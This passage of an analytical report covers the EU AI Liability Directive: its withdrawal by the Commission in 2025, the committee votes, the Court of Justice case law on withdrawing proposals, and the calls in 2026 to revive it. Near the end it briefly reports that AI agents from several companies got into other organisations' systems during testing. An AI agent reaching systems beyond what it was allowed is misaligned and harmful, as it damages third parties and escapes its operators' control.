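At the April hearing, Lagodinsky told Virkkunen that he was "very puzzled" by the reasons for withdrawal and that the Commission needed to consult the co-legislators, Parliament and the Council. Šefčovič had already addressed the point about consultation in February, when he described the list as an invitation to them to debate. At the time of the hearing, the Commission had announced only an intention to withdraw the directive, and its August deadline was still months away.

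The invitation had little effect in the Council. Kroet reported in late February that governments had no plans to discuss the withdrawal at working-party level. Poland, which held the Council presidency until the end of June, had expressed interest in continuing with the AILD, according to the European Parliament's running history of the file. The Commission had followed the form of consultation, but it had announced its preference for withdrawal first and left the other institutions to persuade it otherwise.

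Lagodinsky had good reason to be puzzled, because the Commission's later explanations differed from the published reason, "no foreseeable agreement". According to Sasdelli, Ioana Mazilescu, an official in the Commission's justice department, told IMCO on 18 February that the main reason was difficulties with the file. In April Virkkunen cited the drawbacks of directives and the need to implement the AI Act first. These are reasons for not wanting the law, and would apply even if Parliament and the Council had been close to a deal. Agence Europe headlined its report *Henna Virkkunen evasive in response to criticism*.

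Nannini, again relying on MLex, reports that McGrath, the commissioner formally responsible for the proposal, publicly defended the directive on the same day his colleagues decided to withdraw it. His defence is consistent with the leaked draft, in which the AILD was still a pending file, and suggests that the Commission was not united.

The Commission could have made a better case for its official reason. Nannini describes substantial opposition in the Council during 2024, led by France, which by October was arguing that the proposal was unjustified and could make matters worse. Austria, Belgium and Czechia also had reservations. Croatia, the Netherlands and Sweden were more sympathetic to the aims but found the text too complex. The disclosure rules caused the most discussion because national court procedures differ widely.

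This is stronger evidence for the Commission's prediction than anything in its annex. Still, the Dutch had proposed workshops on how the directive would work in concrete cases. The objections made agreement difficult, but governments had not yet tried to resolve them.

### How IMCO came to reject the directive

The Internal Market and Consumer Protection Committee (IMCO), which was to give JURI an opinion on the AILD, appeared to reverse its position between February and May. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish ECR member drafting the opinion, called the directive "premature and unnecessary" in his January draft and proposed rejecting it. He argued that new legislation would hurt business and that lawmakers should first examine the full impact of the PLD.

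On 18 February, a week after the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal, the political groups' coordinators on the committee voted to keep working on it. Kroet's headline said lawmakers had rejected the Commission's decision, which made the vote sound like an endorsement of the AILD. Eight days later, she reported more cautiously that they would continue "for the time being". By March the committee was still examining the proposal "as originally scheduled", according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, directive on artificial intelligence liability given fragile reprieve*, even though Złotowski strongly opposed keeping it.

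On 20 May, IMCO voted 32 to 15 to adopt an opinion rejecting the directive outright, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. Sasdelli says the EPP, the liberal Renew group and the right-wing Patriots rejected the directive, but he wrongly dates the opinion to February. Nannini wrongly gives May as the date of the February decision to continue.

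The two votes are compatible. In February the coordinators decided to continue the procedure, and the draft opinion already recommended rejection. Supporters of the AILD could have voted to continue in the hope of amending the draft, and opponents because finishing the opinion would put their objections on record. This is an inference, but it explains the sequence without anyone having changed their mind. Schwab and Złotowski both opposed proceeding with the directive at the February meeting, and the EPP leadership's instruction a few days later made a majority for rejection more likely.

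IMCO's reasons largely matched those of industry. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament's Committee on Internal Market and Consumer Protection adopted opinion* lists the directive's overlap with the AI Act and the PLD, a lack of market data, and the Commission's reliance on hypothetical scenarios. The committee also feared that the directive would burden national courts and encourage predatory litigation.

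IMCO's opinion asked JURI, which still had charge of the file, to propose that Parliament reject the directive, but the opinion was not binding. In February the Commission had predicted disagreement without a parliamentary vote to support its prediction. The vote in IMCO, whose remit includes consumer protection, now supported it.

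## The formal withdrawal and the calls in 2026 to bring the rules back

When IMCO voted in May 2025, the European Commission still had almost twelve weeks of its six-month window left. The Commission withdrew the AILD and other proposals on 16 July, at its 2533rd meeting. The Official Journal of the European Union published the list on 6 October as *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025), numbered C/2025/5423. The Commission added no new explanation and referred to its February annex.

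The July decision was not public at first, but spokespeople confirmed it towards the end of that month, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). The Council of the European Union's secretariat sent governments the list on 13 October in *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025). The commissioners took the legal decision in July and the notice made it official in October, so some accounts date the withdrawal to July and others to October.

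### Five proposals fewer

The Commission had listed 37 proposals for withdrawal in February. The October notice has 32 entries, so five had dropped off the list. Agence Europe's *European Commission officially withdraws 32 legislative proposals* (2025) also gives the total as 32.

The best documented of the five is the equal treatment directive, proposed in 2008, which would ban discrimination over religion, disability, age or sexual orientation outside the workplace. It needs unanimity in the Council and has never had it. The European Parliament's *MEPs debate proposed withdrawal of Horizontal Anti-Discrimination Directive* reports that a clear majority of the members who spoke opposed the withdrawal. The commissioner told them that the Commission was waiting for formal written reactions from Parliament and the Council. Associations campaigned against the withdrawal for months, and by 24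 July the Commission had decided to keep the proposal, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission keeps ‘anti-discrimination’ directive on agenda*.

This reprieve is hard to reconcile with the Commission's stated reason for dropping the AILD, because governments had blocked the equal treatment directive for seventeen years and agreement on it was no easier to foresee. But it shows that Šefčovič's invitation to debate the list was genuine, and that a proposal with enough support could survive. The AILD had the support of six organisations, two prominent lawmakers and a divided lead committee, while IMCO had just asked for its rejection.

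### When the Commission may withdraw a proposal

The EU treaties do not expressly mention a power to withdraw proposals. The leading case on this power is *Council v Commission* (C-409/13), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2015.

In 2011 the Commission had proposed a framework for emergency loans and grants to non-EU countries with short-term balance-of-payments problems. Parliament and the Council had been passing a separate law for each award, which took months, and the Commission wanted to approve the awards itself. In early 2013 Parliament and the Council agreed to keep passing separate laws. The Commission warned them from February that it might withdraw the proposal, and it did so on 8 May, when the Council believed a deal was close. The Council sued, with the support of ten governments, and lost.

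The judges reasoned that only the Commission can propose most EU laws, and that it may alter a proposal as long as the Council has not acted. Until then it may also withdraw the proposal. They added that this does not amount to a veto over lawmaking, and they attached conditions:

- The Commission must tell Parliament and the Council its grounds. If one of them challenges the withdrawal, it must support those grounds with "cogent evidence or arguments".
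- It must cooperate sincerely with both. In the 2013 dispute this meant paying due regard to the concerns behind their amendment before pulling the proposal.

The Commission met both conditions. The amendment would have defeated the proposal's purpose, which was to speed up awards. The Commission had also offered a compromise in January 2013 and given its warnings in good time. Its withdrawal letter cited a treaty article and gave no other reason, but the Court accepted this because the Commission had explained itself at earlier meetings.

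Steve Peers (2015), writing on the blog EU Law Analysis, concluded that a withdrawal "seems very easy to justify" procedurally, since the Commission need only announce its intentions at a negotiating meeting or to a Council working party. The limit on timing is stricter. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) explains that the Commission cannot withdraw a proposal once the Council has approved Parliament's first-reading position, because the treaties then treat the law as adopted.

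News reports sometimes make the ruling sound stricter than it was. Fortuna writes in *Commission moves to withdraw greenwashing proposal in another blow to Green Deal* that the Court allowed withdrawals only in justified cases, such as deadlock or a proposal that had become obsolete. Those examples come from the argument of the Council and its allies, who lost the case. The Court approved a withdrawal on a different ground and did not list the permitted grounds.

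### Applying the test to the AILD

The Commission clearly had the power to withdraw the proposal, because the Council had not yet acted on it. Governments had held only preliminary discussions in the Working Party on Civil Law Matters, according to the European Parliament's running history of the file.

The Commission also gave plenty of warning. Five months passed between the February list and the July decision, compared with about ten weeks in 2013. During that time it invited comments, and Virkkunen answered JURI's questions in person. The reprieve for the equal treatment directive is good evidence that the Commission had not made up its mind before it asked, though Lagodinsky could object that it had.

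The Commission's reason for withdrawing the AILD is easier to attack. In 2013 it was reacting to an amendment that Parliament and the Council had agreed. Nobody had amended the AILD, and the Commission withdrew it because it expected that no agreement would be reached. The 2015 judgment does not settle whether such a forecast is enough. If it is, the Commission could withdraw any proposal early and cite the resulting lack of agreement as support for its forecast.

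There was evidence for the Commission's forecast of "no foreseeable agreement". France had led substantial opposition in the Council in 2024, and IMCO voted after the February list but before the July decision. The Commission mentioned neither the opposition nor the vote in the annex or the notice. It may not have needed to, since judges read a short statement of reasons in light of what the other side already knows, and the governments knew their own objections. The shifting explanations would have been more embarrassing in court, because the written reason for withdrawing the AILD was that forecast, but Virkkunen had expressed doubts about directives at a hearing.

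The Court would probably have upheld the withdrawal. It was worried about the Commission stopping lawmakers from passing a law they wanted, and Parliament had never decided whether it wanted this one. Even the narrower test that the Council argued for in its lawsuit would have allowed a withdrawal when a long lack of progress suggested that the proposal would fail. By July 2025 the AILD had been pending for nearly three years, although it was on hold for much of that time because of the AI Act.

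### Parliament went to court over patents only

Parliament never challenged the withdrawal in court. On 3 December 2025 JURI voted by 20 to 2, with one abstention, to recommend against an action over the AILD, according to the European Parliament's *Minutes* (2025). The committee met behind closed doors, and the minutes give only the totals for this vote. Voss was present that day, but his vote is not public.

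Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers* that centre-right opposition was decisive. Progressive members also gave up because they did not want to harm another lawsuit.

That lawsuit concerned the regulation on standard essential patents. JURI backed the lawsuit on 4 November. Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, lodged it on 14 November to meet the deadline, and the full Parliament confirmed it on 25 November by 334 votes to 294, with 11 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament confirms its request for opinion from Court of Justice*.

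The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 14 November 2025* (2026) summarises Parliament's two complaints in case C-727/25. Parliament argues that the Commission ended the procedure prematurely, without legitimate grounds supported by cogent evidence. It also argues that the Commission broke its duty of sincere cooperation by disregarding Parliament's concerns and failing to make its reasons clear.

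Both complaints could have gone into a case about the AILD almost word for word. Unlike with the AILD, though, Parliament had adopted a position on the patent regulation, by a significant majority in 2024, so it could say that the Commission had discarded its work. Preiss (2025), in *SEP Regulation court clash will test EU Commission’s right to withdraw bills*, still thinks Parliament will find the case hard to win, because the 2015 judgment favoured the Commission over a withdrawal made at a later stage of lawmaking. Preiss also notes that the Court could have joined the two cases. Members who cared about patents had reason to avoid that, because the Commission would have answered the AILD part by quoting IMCO.

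No ruling is likely before 2027, according to ip fray's *CJEU publishes European Parliament’s suit against European Commission’s decision* (2026). If Parliament wins, the patent regulation returns to the stage it had reached in the legislative process. The AILD stays withdrawn even then, because Parliament asked the Court to annul only the part of the decision that concerns patents, and the time limit for a separate action has passed.

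Agence Europe's *Tiemo Wölken takes European Commission to court over withdrawal of ‘AILD’ Directive* reports that in July 2025 Wölken, a German Social Democrat, announced legal action over the Commission's lack of transparency about withdrawing the AILD and the patent regulation. The suit that reached the General Court on 26 September concerns access to documents about the patent regulation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit challenging European Commission's withdrawal of proposal for regulation*. The Commission had refused access because it was still deciding, and the suit was brought on the grounds that it had already decided. Since the AILD and the patent regulation moved from one list to the other between the same two drafts, the documents might also help explain the AILD's withdrawal.

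### The question returns

Members of Parliament were asking for the proposal again within a year of JURI's vote, which Bertuzzi had expected to end it for good. In 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI agents had got into other organisations' systems during testing, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

These incidents gave supporters the real cases that Czechia had complained were missing in 2024. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance. Uuk said that the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, Benifei, Voss and others saw gaps in the law, because neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when a large company's experiment harms them. Lawmakers also called for the directive's revival in a written question to the Commission,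 E-10-2026-003743.

*European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) summarises the case Benifei made for new rules in the same podcast. The AI Act has no general system of civil liability, so a fine can punish a company without compensating the victim. The withdrawal also left victims with the old difficulty of proving fault and causation, which becomes harder when an AI system makes decisions by itself.

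Virkkunen repeated at an AI summit in Dublin in October that the AI Act is enough to deal with the risks of autonomous agents. The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and Uuk says it began asking companies about their safety practices around three weeks later. Enforcement does not answer Benifei's argument, because it may prevent the next incident but does not compensate an organisation that has already paid to clean up its systems.

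The AILD might not have helped that organisation. Under Voss's timetable, nobody could have relied on the directive before 2028, so the withdrawal made no difference to anyone harmed in 2026. Even if the directive had been in force, a general-purpose agent in a test would probably not have counted as high-risk, so the victim could not have used the disclosure rules. A court might also have refused to presume causation, because the companies had announced what their agents did. The hard question would have been whether the companies had been careless, and courts would still have decided that under national law.

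Benifei's argument is stronger for people like the rejected job applicant, who cannot see what a system did to them. The incidents revived interest in the directive, but it was not written for cases like these incidents.

### The debate of 22 October 2026

The question reached the full Parliament in a debate officially about global AI governance. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, describes a split within the parties that support the Commission's president.

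Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to propose the legislation again. Van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Nobody would call the charger innovative, she said, and the manufacturer would have to pay. She also told the Commission to stop scrapping rules to please Donald Trump, although there is little evidence that American pressure caused the AILD's withdrawal.

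Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the Greens and Socialists were living on a different planet. She argued that Europe already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which do not apply yet, and that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. Schwab had made the same argument in 2025, that lawmakers should wait to see how the existing law works. But Kokalari had helped to lengthen that wait by co-leading Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, the 2026 law that postponed a core part of the AI Act.

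Unlike the other speakers, Voss, the former rapporteur for the AILD, proposed an international inspection regime modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before AI systems enter the market, notification of incidents and liability requirements. However, this would need agreement among governments well beyond the EU, whose 27 member states had failed to agree on a fairly modest directive.

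Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, answered for the Commission. He said it had supported the directive but had met "a big reluctance by the Council". He added that Parliament and the governments had not agreed on a text, and that the Commission had not expected them to do so soon. He also pointed to the AI Act and the revised PLD, which cover some aspects of liability.

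Síkela named the Council as the obstacle, a detail missing from the official reason, and this fits what is known of the Council's talks. The rest of his account needs qualifying. Parliament and the Council had reached no agreement because they had never begun to negotiate with each other. His statement that the Commission supported the directive matches McGrath's public defence of it, but not Virkkunen's remarks to JURI two months after the listing. Síkela was also speaking twenty months later about a file he was not responsible for.

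### The old text or a wider law

Agius Saliba and van Sparrentak were on the same side in the debate, but they asked for different things.

Agius Saliba wants the directive back. Since the Commission has withdrawn it and nobody challenged the withdrawal, Parliament cannot resume work on the 2022 text, and the Commission would have to make a new proposal. The Commission could reuse the old wording, but governments that disliked it in 2024 could raise the same objections.

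Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. This proposal responds much more directly to the incidents of 2026. The AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, although not testing in real-world conditions. The revised PLD covers products that companies have put on the market or into service. The AILD was not limited to products on sale, but it took its most useful duties from the AI Act, where they were written mainly for finished high-risk systems.

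Her charger comparison also points towards liability without fault, which the AILD never offered. The revised PLD, which the EU has already adopted, will give ordinary consumers much of what she described when its rules start to apply seven weeks after the debate. But it gives no claim to a company whose servers an agent breaks into during a test. The case for a wider act therefore rests on business victims, harm during development, and losses the PLD leaves out, such as discrimination.

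Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. His framework is narrower than van Sparrentak's act, but goes further than the European trade associations were willing to accept in 2025.

Socialists and Greens do not have a majority in Parliament, so they would need votes from the liberals or the centre-right. The liberal Renew group had helped to reject the AILD in IMCO. On 10 November 2026 it held a seminar on children and AI companions, where Megan Garcia spoke. Her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, and she believes that chatbots contributed to his death. In *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), Renew recalled the Commission's promise to assess whether a new liability proposal was warranted. It wrote that one question for the assessment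 is how easily families can seek redress when a child suffers harm.

Renew was treating the assessment as still due 21 months after the Commission had promised it. This was not a call to bring back the AILD, however, and some of these families could soon have a claim under the revised PLD.
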